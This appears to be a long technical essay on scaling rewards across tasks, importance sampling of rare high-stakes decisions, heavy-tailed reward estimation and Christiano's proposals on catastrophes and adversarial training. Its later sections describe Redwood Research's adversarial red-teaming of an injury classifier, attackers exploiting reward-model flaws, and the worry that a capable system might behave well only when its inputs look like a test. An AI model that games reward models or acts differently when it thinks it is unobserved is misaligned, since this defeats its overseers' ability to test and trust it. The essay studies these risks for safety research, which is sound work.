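Researchers who train one network on many robot tasks mostly use a separate scale for each task. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) describe larger rewards as an "implicit task prioritization" and divide each task's rewards by the highest return seen so far in that task. On nine humanoid tasks, this worked better with a classification loss than with squared error. However, the divisor never falls, so one exceptionally high return would permanently shrink the other scaled rewards in its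 task.

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) identifies a separate problem with shared statistics. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage before dividing by the standard deviation. If one task's returns are much higher, subtracting a shared mean can make every advantage in another task negative, including those of good actions. Corrado and colleagues avoided this by normalising each task separately, and their agents needed less data to learn. Subtracting each task's own mean but dividing all tasks by the same number would also avoid the problem, and would preserve the tasks' relative size. Corrado and colleagues assume that all tasks are equally important, so they had no reason to prefer this.

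The choice of task can introduce the same assumption. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one model on several types of four-legged robot and gives each type its own scale, using the same percentile range of returns as DreamerV3. The paper calls this an "adaptive equalizer". A robot with large penalties for straining its motors has its whole signal scaled down. That helps if the penalties are large only because they are in different units, but it discards useful information if that robot's motors are more expensive to replace.

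Similar reward scales across tasks seem to make learning easier. Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, has two versions of its rewards. In the older version, the reward for picking up and placing an object reaches about 1,200 per step, while the newer one keeps the rewards for every task between 0 and 10. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained several multi-task methods on both versions, and all of them did better with the newer one. On ten tasks, the success rate rose from 26.2% to 73.6% for PaCo and from 61.4% to 83.2% for MOORE. The newer rewards also differ in design, so scale may not explain the whole gain. Success rate also counts every task equally, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would have earned more in a common unit.

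Separate scales also require task labels, which real decisions may lack. *AMAGO-2* (2024) avoids the need for labels by using training losses that do not grow with a task's values, and it reports higher success across 45 Meta-World tasks.

### Scaling the parts of one reward

Robot rewards often add up several components, such as progress toward a goal and a penalty for using energy. Scaling each component separately is riskier than scaling each task separately, because it can change which action scores best in the same situation. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of $100 and another has one of $0.10. Action A earns $50 more than action B on the first and $0.10 less on the second, so A is better by $49.90. Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives A a gain of 0.5 on the first and a loss of 1 on the second, so B looks better. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), on agents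 that plan tasks on mobile phones, gives this reason for dividing the combined reward by one shared number.

Robotics papers differ on whether to normalise advantages before or after combining them. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) normalises the advantage of each group of rewards separately, then multiplies it by a weight that the engineers choose. This replaces the original scales with the weights, which is reasonable if the engineers trust their weights more than the raw sizes. *PUMA* (2026), on a four-legged robot that runs obstacle courses, adds up the weighted advantages and normalises only the sum, which keeps their relative scales.

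In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) keep the reward components separate but divide them all by the standard deviation of their sum, because standardising each one independently would erase the ratios between them. Their full method beat ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard robot tasks, but most of the improvement came from another part of the method, which adjusts the gradients when those of different components conflict. Without that adjustment, using separate value estimates for each component gave an average gain of only 2.1% on the standard tasks, and results on two harder custom tasks fell by 12%.

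## Oversampling high-stakes decisions and scaling their rewards down

Dividing each task's rewards by its own scale lets one learning rate suit every task, but it makes high-stakes tasks count for less. Drawing those tasks more often can undo this. If a training process divides the rewards of task i by σ_i and also draws the task σ_i times as often, its updates follow the gradient of

Σ (p_i × σ_i) × (J_i / σ_i) = Σ p_i × J_i

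which is the total reward, apart from a constant that makes the new frequencies add up to 1.

Christiano's proposal does the same for single decisions. If a kind of decision comes up 1,000 times as often in training as it naturally would, the training process divides its rewards by 1,000. Rewards are then roughly the same size in every episode, so an ordinary algorithm can handle them. Training also includes many more high-stakes cases, which clipping and normalisation cannot provide.

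### Why the total stays the same

Let p(x) be the natural frequency of situation x and r(x) the policy's expected reward there. The training process draws situations from a different distribution q, called the *proposal distribution*. The ratio q/p is the *oversampling factor*, and its inverse p/q is the *importance weight*. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

E_p[r] = Σ p(x) r(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × r(x) = E_q[r × p/q]

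So the average weighted reward under q equals the average plain reward under p. The same step works for the policy gradient:

E_p[A ∇ log π] = E_q[(p/q) × A ∇ log π]

The situations come from q, but the policy still chooses its own actions. Dividing the rewards by q/p also divides the advantage by q/p.

The identity requires the proposal q to be positive wherever p is positive and the reward is nonzero. If q never draws a situation, the total omits that situation's contribution, and no weight can restore it.

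Scaling the rewards down also requires the right value of p/q. If every value is off by the same factor, only the effective learning rate changes, but an engineer who thinks $10,000 decisions are twice as common as they are will give them twice the weight they should have. Measuring the frequency of rare decisions takes a lot of data. According to *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018), a set of lecture slides adapted from Owen's textbook, estimating a small probability ε to within 10% takes about 100/ε samples. In the six-range example, decisions above $1,000 have a probability of 0.000009, so estimating it that precisely would take about 11 million natural episodes.

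Engineers can avoid measuring p by drawing from a log of past decisions. In *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015) give each stored example a sampling weight and correct for it, without needing a formula for p. But the correction preserves the total of the log, and as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) points out, a finite pool of cases may not match the conditions in which a system will work. If a log contains a single top-range decision, drawing it 16,000 times teaches the policy nothing about other top-range decisions.

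If the engineer guesses the stakes wrong, the gradient estimate is noisier but still correct on average, because the correction depends on how often the process actually drew each example. For example, Alain and colleagues use slightly outdated sampling weights because computing fresh ones for every example would take too long.

### How often to draw each decision

Any q that meets these conditions gives the right average, so the reason to prefer one over another is noise. With n episodes, the variance of the estimated total is

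(1/n) × (E_q[(r p/q)²] − μ²)

where μ is the true total. Only the first term depends on q. The mean of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its mean, so

E_q[(r p/q)²] ≥ (E_q[|r| p/q])² = (E_p|r|)²

The right-hand side no longer contains q, so no proposal can do better than this. A proposal reaches the limit when |r| p/q is the same for every case, which means

q ∝ p × |r|

The best proposal distribution samples each case in proportion to its natural frequency times |r|, the size of the reward being averaged. If every reward were positive and known in advance, a single episode sampled this way would give the exact total, but sampling would then be unnecessary. When rewards are random, the root mean square of the reward in each situation replaces |r|. If each decision pays either S dollars or nothing, with the same success rate everywhere, this root mean square is proportional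 to S, so the best proposal samples each decision in proportion to its frequency times its stakes.

In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) credits this rule to Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*. In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, Andral (2022) finds the importance sampling identity in an earlier paper, which Herman Kahn wrote in June 1949. Physicists were then calculating how much radiation gets through thick shields. They forced more of the simulated neutrons into the regions that mattered and corrected for this afterwards. The statistician W. Edwards Deming soon pointed out that survey researchers had known the method for years as sampling "with probability in proportion to size".

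The closest result from surveys is by Neyman (1934). Suppose a population consists of several groups, or *strata*, and researchers can make a fixed number of observations. They get the most accurate estimate of the population total by allocating observations to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it, which is called *Neyman allocation*. They then weight each stratum's average by its size in the population, so oversampling a stratum doesn't give it extra weight in the estimate.

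Neyman's example came from a survey of the Polish working class. Districts where 60% of people were workers deserved a larger sample than districts where 5% were, but Neyman cautioned against leaving out the second kind altogether, because they might contain as many workers in total. Similarly, when the tail exponent is 1, one-cent decisions may have as much at stake in total as high-stakes decisions.

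### The six ranges under importance sampling

In the six-range example, the mean stake is about $0.138, so making q proportional to stakes times p gives an oversampling factor of S/0.138. A $10,000 decision comes up about 72,000 times as often as it naturally would, while a one-cent decision comes up about a fourteenth as often. Every range gets a sixth of the episodes:

| Stakes | Natural episodes in 100,000 | Episodes under q | Average oversampling factor |
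|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 to $0.10 | 90,000 | 16,667 | 0.185 |
| $0.10 to $1 | 9,000 | 16,667 | 1.85 |
| $1 to $10 | 900 | 16,667 | 18.5 |
| $10 to $100 | 90 | 16,667 | 185 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 9 | 16,667 | 1,850 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.9 | 16,667 | 18,500 |

A successful decision earns S dollars, and dividing by S/0.138 leaves $0.138 whatever S was.

Suppose the policy succeeds half the time at every scale and earns nothing otherwise, so the true total is $0.069 per episode. Under natural sampling, the mean square of the stakes is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, and half the decisions fail, so the mean square reward is 50. The variance of an average over n episodes is therefore about 50/n. For a standard error of 10% of the total, or $0.0069, n must be

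50 / 0.0069² ≈ 1,050,000

Under q, each rescaled reward is either $0.138 or zero with equal chances. Its standard deviation is $0.069, the same as its mean, so the answer is

(0.069 / 0.0069)² = 100

A rough idea of the stakes is almost as good. If the engineer knows only which tenfold range each decision belongs to, Neyman allocation also gives each range a sixth of the episodes, and about 210 episodes are enough. If the engineer can guess individual stakes, but a random half of the guesses are ten times too high, it takes about 500 episodes. Engineers may not be able to guess stakes even this well before training.

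These figures measure how quickly an average settles, not how quickly a policy learns. In the toy policy with the single parameter θ, a learning rate of 2.9 now moves θ by 0.1 for every decision, whether the stake is one cent or $10,000. If each range had its own parameter, the policy would see the 33 top-range decisions it needs after about 200 episodes instead of 3.7 million, but the bottom range would also take about 200 episodes, compared with only 37 under natural sampling. A neural network with shared parameters may behave quite differently.

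Alain and colleagues found that less noise does not always improve the result. They trained a network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, sampling images according to the size of their gradients. Over 50 runs with each of two groups of settings, it fitted the training images faster than one trained in the ordinary way, but both ended with an error of about 7.5% on new images. Alain and colleagues suspect that the noise in ordinary training helps prevent overfitting.

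### What matters for gradients

Training needs an accurate gradient, which is a vector, rather than an accurate total. The proof still works if "noise" means the sum of the variances of the gradient's components. The best proposal then samples each case in proportion to its frequency times the length of its gradient. *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Zhang, 2014) gives an early version of this rule, and Alain and colleagues prove it in full.

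In a policy gradient, this length depends on the advantage and on the size of ∇ log π. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separate the two by assuming that the size of ∇ log π in a situation does not depend on the reward. The best proposal is then

q ∝ p × σ × √G

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own attempts at that situation, and G is the average squared length of ∇ log π there.

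If a decision earns S dollars with probability u and nothing otherwise, σ is S × √(u(1 − u)), so it depends on both the stakes and how uncertain the outcome is. A $10,000 decision that the policy gets right 99% of the time has a σ of $995, and a $2,000 decision that it gets right half the time has a σ of $1,000. If the two are equally common and have the same G, they should get about the same number of episodes. Oversampling by stakes alone would give the first five times as many episodes as the second.

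Several recent methods for training language models use similar rules to set the number of attempts at each prompt. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a number proportional to the standard deviation and identifies this rule with Neyman allocation. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) starts from the same rule but uses u(1 − u) as a stand-in for the standard deviation, which favours uncertain prompts more strongly than its square root would. When a correct answer always earns 1, these formulas depend only on uncertainty and do not account for stakes.

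The success rate is also unknown until the policy has tried the prompt, so the method in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts it from earlier results. Such estimates can be badly wrong for hard decisions. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail. The estimated σ is then zero, and a proposal based on it would never draw that decision again, even if the decision were worth $10,000.

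### When the weights are missing or too large

Oversampling high-stakes decisions without scaling their rewards down gives them too much influence. Suppose there are 1,000 small decisions for every large one, and the policy must use one rule for both. A cautious rule earns $1 on each small decision and $400 on the large one, or $1,400 in total. A bold rule earns $0.50 on each small decision and $800 on the large one, or $1,300 in total. If training samples the two kinds equally often without rescaling, the cautious rule averages $200.50 and the bold one $400.25, so training favours the bold rule even though it earns less. Multiplying the rewards by the correct weights, about 2 for small decisions and 0.002 for large ones, changes the averages to $1.40 and $1.30, so training favours the cautious rule.

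In the six-range example, the same mistake would raise the top range's share of the total from a sixth to 90%. Wang and colleagues accept a bias of this kind in their practical algorithm, which draws uncertain situations more often without computing p/q. The algorithm still outperforms standard methods on most of their benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not mix one-cent and $10,000 decisions.

The opposite danger is a proposal that rarely draws important decisions. Suppose ordinary decisions contribute $0.10 to the average reward. Another kind makes up 1% of natural cases, but the engineer thinks it trivial and draws it only once in 100,000 episodes, so its weight is 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000. If these decisions earn $10 each, they contribute another $0.10, and the true average is $0.20. A batch of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate is then about $0.10.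 In the other 1% of batches, a single weighted reward of $10,000 raises the estimate to about $10.10. The estimate is correct on average over many batches, but it is too low in most of them, and the rest contain the kind of enormous reward that importance sampling was supposed to remove.

Neyman gave the same warning about surveys: a wrong adjustment can do worse than sampling every stratum in proportion to its size.

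### Checking for uneven weights

A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, defined as

n_e = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each sample. It equals the number of samples if all the weights are the same, and falls toward 1 as one weight dominates.

Owen gives an example in which a reasonable-looking proposal failed. The aim was to estimate the chance that a ten-task software project, which takes about 18 days on average, would take more than 70 days. Only two of 10,000 ordinary simulations ran that long. Making every task take four times as long on average produced many more overruns, but 10,000 simulations then had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them held 43% of the weight. Slowing only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, reduced the variance about 1,200-fold compared with ordinary simulation.

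The first attempt failed because the weight of a simulation is the product of the weights of its ten tasks. Long episodes have the same problem if the training process changes the odds at every step. Twenty steps with weights of either 2 or ½ can produce a total weight anywhere from about a millionth to about a million. Zhao and Chen avoid the product in simulations of telecommunication queues by giving each state of the queue one weight, which a neural network learns to estimate (*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, 2025). Christiano's version needs only one weight per episode because each episode is a single decision. A longer episode also needs only one weight if the training process oversamples only its starting situation.

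An estimate can be accurate despite a low effective sample size. In the six-range example, q has an effective sample size of about 14% of the number of episodes, because one-cent decisions have weights near 14 and large ones have weights near zero. The estimate of total reward is still very accurate, since the large weights fall on tiny rewards. But measuring the share of decisions that the policy gets right would take about 13 times as many episodes from q as from natural sampling. In a more extreme case from Hesterberg, a proposal reduced the variance of one estimate 37-fold and increased that of another 1,433-fold.

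### Three ways to limit the weights

The safest remedy is to draw some of the episodes from the natural distribution. Hesterberg calls this a *defensive mixture*:

q_mix = λp + (1 − λ)q

Since q_mix is never less than λp, no weight can exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The mixture adds no bias as long as the weights use q_mix instead of q.

With λ = 0.1, the neglected $10 decisions would come up about once in 1,000 episodes with a weight of 9.9, so each would add about $0.10 to the estimate from a batch instead of $10. When the original proposal was good, few extra episodes are needed. In the six-range example, the number would rise from 100 to about 107, and rescaled rewards for success would range from about $0.06 to $0.15 instead of all being $0.138.

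Alain and colleagues add a constant to every sampling weight, which amounts to the same kind of mixture. They needed a larger constant when the learning rate was higher, and the larger constant removed part of the noise reduction.

Capping the weights is simpler and keeps training stable, but like reward clipping, it changes the objective by discarding part of the value. If the cap is 10, a decision with a true weight of 1,000 counts for a hundredth of what it should. The undersampled decisions would then contribute $0.001 instead of $0.10, and the estimated total would average about $0.10, however many episodes the training process ran. The bias is worst for the decisions that the proposal undersamples most.

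*Self-normalised* weights divide the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes:

estimate = Σ w r / Σ w

This is useful when the engineer knows p/q only up to a constant, because the constant cancels. It requires q to be positive wherever p is, even where the reward is zero. The estimate is biased because the same random weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

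Self-normalisation does little to correct the estimates from a bad proposal. In the example with the neglected decisions, it would reduce the occasional estimate of $10.10 to about $5.08, still 25 times the true value, and the other 99% of batches would still miss those decisions. It can also make estimates less accurate when the proposal is good. In the six-range example, it would overestimate the total by about 6% on average with 100 episodes, and reaching a standard error of 10% would take about 690 episodes instead of 100. The sum of the weights depends mostly on how many one-cent decisions are sampled, so dividing by it adds noise to rescaled rewards that were already nearly equal.

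## Treating very rare, very costly decisions as a separate problem

Importance sampling works best when the training process can draw as many different high-stakes cases as it needs. With a log of past decisions, it can only draw cases that happened. In the six-range example, a log of one million decisions holds about nine worth more than $1,000. If that range gets a sixth of one million training draws, or 166,667, each case comes up about 18,500 times.

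The weights preserve only the log's own total, and both the number of top-range cases and their stakes vary from log to log. The total stakes recorded in the top range therefore have a standard deviation of about 41% of their expected value, and replaying the cases doesn't reduce it. The lack of variety may be a worse problem. If top-range decisions come in 20 equally common kinds, the log will contain about seven of those kinds on average, and the policy will get no practice on the rest.

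A log also records only the outcome of the action that was taken. If a $5,000 decision went badly, the log doesn't show what the other option would have earned. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) includes this limitation in its account of learning from logged data.

A simulator could supply 166,667 different top-range cases and score any action in each. The importance weights then work as before if the cases are realistic and the engineer knows how common each kind is. But if the simulator models one kind of emergency incorrectly, more training on it will reinforce the wrong response.

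Some researchers therefore treat very rare, very costly decisions as a separate problem. Christiano doubts that anyone really knows how to cope with them.

### Averages when the variance is infinite

Even measuring a policy's performance is hard when a few rewards dominate the sum. The variance in the six-range example is finite only because stakes stop at $10,000. Without an upper limit, a power law has a finite mean only if its tail exponent is above 1, and a finite variance only if it is above 2. Between 1 and 2, the sample average approaches the true mean slowly, and one huge value can pull it far away at any point.

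In a small demonstration, Behnamnia and colleagues averaged samples from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 and a mean of 1, and repeated this 10,000 times. The variance of the averages was 1.54 with 10 samples per average and still 0.84 with 10,000. If the samples had a finite variance, this variance would have fallen a thousandfold. Their proposed estimator gives large values less influence. Its variance was only 0.03 with 10,000 samples, but its estimates were about 16% too low at every sample size.

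Two older methods do approach the true mean. A *truncated mean* counts any value above a threshold as zero and raises the threshold as data accumulate. *Median-of-means* splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so a single huge value can distort only one block's average.

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analysed both methods for distributions in which only the moment of order 1 + ε is finite. That moment is the average of |X|^(1+ε), with ε between 0 and 1, and for a power law it is finite when 1 + ε is below the tail exponent. With n samples, the error of either method is then at most of the order of

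n^(−ε/(1+ε))

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a matching lower bound, which means that no estimator can improve on this rate for every such distribution. The amount of data required rises steeply as ε falls:

| ε | Error shrinks in proportion to | Extra data for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
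| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | n^(−1/11) | 100 billion times |

As n grows, the plain average's error shrinks at the same rate as the robust methods' errors. The robust methods mainly protect against occasional enormous errors. If the variance σ² is finite, Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantees limit the error, with 99% confidence, to 10σ/√n for a plain average and about 12σ/√n for median-of-means. If the engineer will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error, the limits become 1,000σ/√n for the plain average and 21σ/√n for median-of-means.

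If stakes have a tail exponent of 1 and no upper limit, their mean is infinite. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) points out that neither robust method is valid in this case. It averages medians instead, which can locate the centre of a very noisy measurement. But stakes with an infinite mean have no finite total for training to preserve, so any practical use of Christiano's example needs a cap on the stakes.

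### What the theory proves for sequences of decisions

Theorists have extended these results to *Markov decision processes*, in which each action affects the situations that follow. They measure *regret*, the total shortfall in reward over all episodes compared with the best fixed policy. An early paper, *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang, 2021), showed that learning heavy-tailed rewards eventually becomes harder than learning how actions change the situation.

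*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for losses with a finite moment of order α, where 1 < α ≤ 2. If an adversary changes the losses from episode to episode, regret grows no faster than about T^(1/α) + √T. If the loss distributions stay fixed, it grows only as (log T)². When the algorithm doesn't know how actions change the situation, both results require the average loss to stay non-negative after removing losses beyond any given size.

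The constant in front of the logarithm can be enormous, so logarithmic growth may be less of an improvement than it sounds. The constant depends on the gap between the best and next-best actions, raised to the power −1/(α − 1). Halving the gap doubles this factor when α = 2 and multiplies it by 1,024 when α = 1.1.

The algorithm ignores any loss above a threshold. The threshold rises over time, and it is lower for actions that the policy rarely takes or that belong to situations it rarely reaches. With α = 1.5, an action that comes up nine times in a million episodes has a threshold about 2,300 times lower than one that comes up in every episode. The algorithm is therefore most likely to ignore large losses on rare decisions. To compensate, it lowers its estimate of the loss for rarely tried actions, which encourages the policy to try them again.

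*Quantile of Means* (2026) extends a regret bound to non-negative losses with no upper limit, as long as their variance is finite. The algorithm doesn't need the variance as an input. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) reduces computation by using each observation once instead of going back over all earlier data. It proves its result for problems with a single decision per round and discusses the extension to sequences of decisions without proving it.

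### Lucky rewards and large stakes

All of these bounds concern rewards that vary unpredictably after the same action in the same situation. A large reward may instead be a predictable result of a good decision in a high-stakes case. In the six-range example, $10,000 decisions are rare, but they always pay that amount when the policy chooses well. This difference affects the regret bound in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023), because the bound's main term vanishes when rewards and the effects of actions are deterministic.

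A robust average computed only from the rewards can't distinguish these cases. Suppose each decision in the six-range example pays its full stakes, and an engineer wants 99% confidence in the estimated mean. The truncated mean of Bubeck and colleagues would count the 100,000th reward as zero if it exceeded about $1,470, and the millionth if it exceeded about $4,660. Median-of-means would split a million rewards into 37 blocks of about 27,000. Nearly four in five blocks would contain no top-range decision, so the median would be near $0.12, while the true mean is $0.138. The plain average has a standard error of $0.01 on the same data, so median-of-means would usually be less accurate here.

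If the engineer knows the stakes beforehand, it is better to divide them out, as importance sampling does, and use robust estimation only for the remaining randomness.

Discarding large rewards makes more sense when they are mistakes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) includes a test with language models in which an attacker looks for text that exploits flaws in a *reward model*, the network that scores answers during training. The scores can then have a heavy tail even though nothing valuable has happened. Training that kept those scores at full size would reward the exploit.

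### Catastrophes as failures instead of large losses

Some decisions are so costly that including their losses in dollars makes the training problem worse. *Online Learning 3*, an essay on learning to avoid catastrophes, notes that ordinary regret bounds are often proportional to the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. Adding a $10 million loss to the six-range example would make such a bound about 1,000 times weaker, even if that loss almost never occurred.

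Christiano had earlier suggested removing these outcomes from the scale. In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are "not willing to let it happen even a single time". His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In Christiano's model, each episode produces a *transcript* of what the agent observed and did, and an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. During training, an *oracle* can examine any transcript, including an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. The oracle might be a person, or a person working with an AI system if the agent is too sophisticated for a person to judge alone. It should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible enough that people could expect the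 agent to handle them. The agent can't consult the oracle during a real episode.

An algorithm's performance then has two measures, the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and its total reward if it doesn't. The aim is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

With unlimited computing power, training an agent to avoid catastrophes would be straightforward. Before each real episode, the training process would run the agent in every possible environment. If it found a catastrophic transcript, it would add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano argues that this process must eventually stop if the learning algorithm is competent. It is impractical, however, because the number of possible environments is exponentially large.

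He therefore replaces the full search with a game. A second system, the adversary, plays the role of the environment and receives +1 if it leads the agent into a catastrophe and −1 otherwise. The agent proceeds to a real episode only after avoiding catastrophe in N games in a row. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which one system searches for failures in another, which then trains on them.

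This procedure does not use the size of the damage. A failure that would cost $10 million and one that would cost $10 billion both give a reward of −1, so neither can destabilise the network. In the six-range example, training would not require an estimate of how rare such cases are either, because it searches for failures instead of estimating an average.

The drawback of this approach is that people have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable regardless of the benefit. If they mark every $10,000 mistake as a catastrophe, the best policy may refuse nearly all risky work, including profitable work. Ordinary high-stakes decisions also have an upside, and a procedure that only detects disasters won't teach a policy to take a rare opportunity.

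The model also assumes that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever happens. One commenter on the essay objected that this is impossible if the oracle judges only outcomes, because an environment could produce a terrible outcome regardless of what the agent did. The oracle must instead judge whether the agent's decision was bad, given what the agent could have known. *Online Learning 2*, the essay before *Online Learning 3*, also requires a separate training phase in which failures do no harm, a condition that no longer holds if the system can affect the world outside its simulation.

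### When average performance is enough

Christiano's later essay *Low-Stakes Alignment* describes the opposite case. A setting is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Whether a setting is low-stakes therefore depends on how much damage a system can do before someone corrects it, and not only on how much harm one decision can do. A $10,000 mistake may be low-stakes for a large company that retrains its system every day.

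In this setting, the system can learn from the decisions that come up, so nobody has to imagine every difficult case in advance. If the world changes, the system may do badly until it is retrained, but the total harm from its mistakes stays small.

The formal version defines U_t(y) as the expected utility if the system gives output y at time t and behaves well from then on. The difference in U_t between two outputs is at most ρ. The system can learn from all data up to time t before it has to make decision t + k, so k measures the delay in retraining. The goal is a total utility within

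O(ρ × k × √T)

of what a well-behaved system would achieve over T decisions. The notation O(...) leaves out a constant factor.

The argument splits the total shortfall into the shortfalls of single decisions. U_t already assumes good behaviour after time t, so the utility of acting well at time t + 1 equals the utility of the system's actual output at time t. Adding the single shortfalls therefore cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the shortfall of the whole sequence. Gradient descent keeps that sum within the bound if the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the process can measure U_t accurately. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so Christiano relies on a less formal argument that the networks will learn about as well.

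The factor ρ is why average-case training fails when one decision can be very costly. Suppose k is 1,000 and the missing constant is 1. If every decision is worth one cent, the bound falls to a tenth of the total value at stake after 100 million decisions. In the six-range example, ρ is $10,000 while the mean stake is only $0.138, so reaching a tenth takes about 5 × 10^17 decisions. Training may do far better than this worst case, but the guarantee is useless in practice. A good average over later decisions also doesn't help if a single decision can destroy the company or disable the retraining process.

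Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world in which big changes can happen only in thousands of small steps. An AI system could still cause great harm there if people didn't understand what the steps added up to. He uses the low-stakes setting to study whether the objective is right, and leaves preventing catastrophes as the other half of the problem.

### A test of adversarial training

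Sampling ordinary cases is a slow way to confirm that a system is reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million episodes takes about three million episodes without a failure. An adversary that looks for failures can find them much faster.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this approach in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). One language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, the *classifier*, rejected any continuation in which someone got hurt. These fictional injuries stood in for a real catastrophe. Ziegler explained in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that careful human checks are too expensive for every decision, so the trained system itself has to be right almost every time.

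After training the classifier on ordinary examples, Ziegler and colleagues paid people to write stories that it would wrongly accept. They also automatically paraphrased earlier stories that had fooled it, and gave the attackers a tool that helped them rewrite a story until the classifier accepted it. They then trained the classifier on these failures and repeated the attacks.

Before adversarial training, the classifier had already reduced the rate of injurious continuations on ordinary prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. But an attacker with the tool could still find a failure every 13 minutes, and an attacker without it every 20 minutes. Adversarial training raised these times to 26 and 44 minutes without making the classifier worse on ordinary stories.

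Doubling the attackers' time is progress, but Redwood Research had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find. Its retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, says the project fell well short of that. Random sampling still turned up injuries, and adversarial training had not made those failures rarer. The team thought a different task definition might have worked better, so the experiment does not rule out the method.

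Christiano's more general worry about relying on an adversary is that if each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, training will find only the first few dozen. The system will still encounter situations that nobody tried. He has also considered *verification*, proving that no input can cause a certain kind of failure. This removes the need to find each failure, but it requires a precise definition of the failure, which is hard to write for something like "someone gets hurt".

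More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed using a model's internal workings to estimate the frequency of catastrophe, and training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This requires estimators that do at least as well as sampling for any network design. ARC presents these as a research goal, so the proposal cannot yet replace an adversary.

### Simulated emergencies may not look real

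Simulators and adversaries both train a system on artificial emergencies, and the system might learn to tell these from real ones, even without any intention to deceive. For example, if a driving simulator draws pedestrians with slightly wrong shadows, a network may learn to brake for the wrong shadows. A more worrying possibility is that a capable system behaves well when its inputs look like a test and pursues other aims when they don't.

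Language models have sometimes said they suspected they were being tested. Such a remark doesn't show that the model could tell tests from real use, because it might be equally suspicious in real use. The remark also doesn't show that the suspicion changed how the model acted.

Oversampling very costly cases gives a system some reason to suspect that any such case is simulated. In the example at the start of this section, a simulator would supply about 18,500 top-range cases for each real one in the log. A system that knew this would need evidence 18,500 times more likely in a real case than in a simulated one before it thought the two equally probable. This can help the engineer, because a system that can't tell the two apart has to behave well in both to pass the tests. But a live bank connection or a news story that no simulator could have predicted might provide evidence that strong.

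A transcript can meet Christiano's requirement of looking plausible to the oracle and may still contain clues that it is fake, which the agent can detect. *Relaxed adversarial training*, which *Low vs High Stakes Alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's work, also covers, avoids the need for perfect forgeries by letting the adversary describe an emergency that it can't produce. The training process penalises the agent if it would probably cause a catastrophe in that situation. However, someone then has to work out how the agent would behave on an input that nobody can give it.

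Christiano also suggests looking inside the network. He argues that if a system uses its intelligence against people, it must rely on abilities it exercised during training, so signs of this failure may be visible even on ordinary cases. The argument applies less to simple incompetence, such as braking for the wrong shadows. For those failures, engineers still need simulated cases that closely resemble the real ones.

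## Can high-stakes cases be found before training on them?

A training process can oversample high-stakes decisions only if there is some way to identify them. Shah raised this objection to Christiano's proposal in the newsletter that summarised it and in a comment under the essay. Shah also suggested that when a very large reward turns up, the process could reduce the reward and sample that case more often in future. Shah thought something like this might work but couldn't yet see how.

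### Reducing a large reward after it appears

For a single stored case, one update with a reward of $10,000 can be split into 1,000 updates with a reward of $10 each, which keeps the total reward the same and makes each update small.

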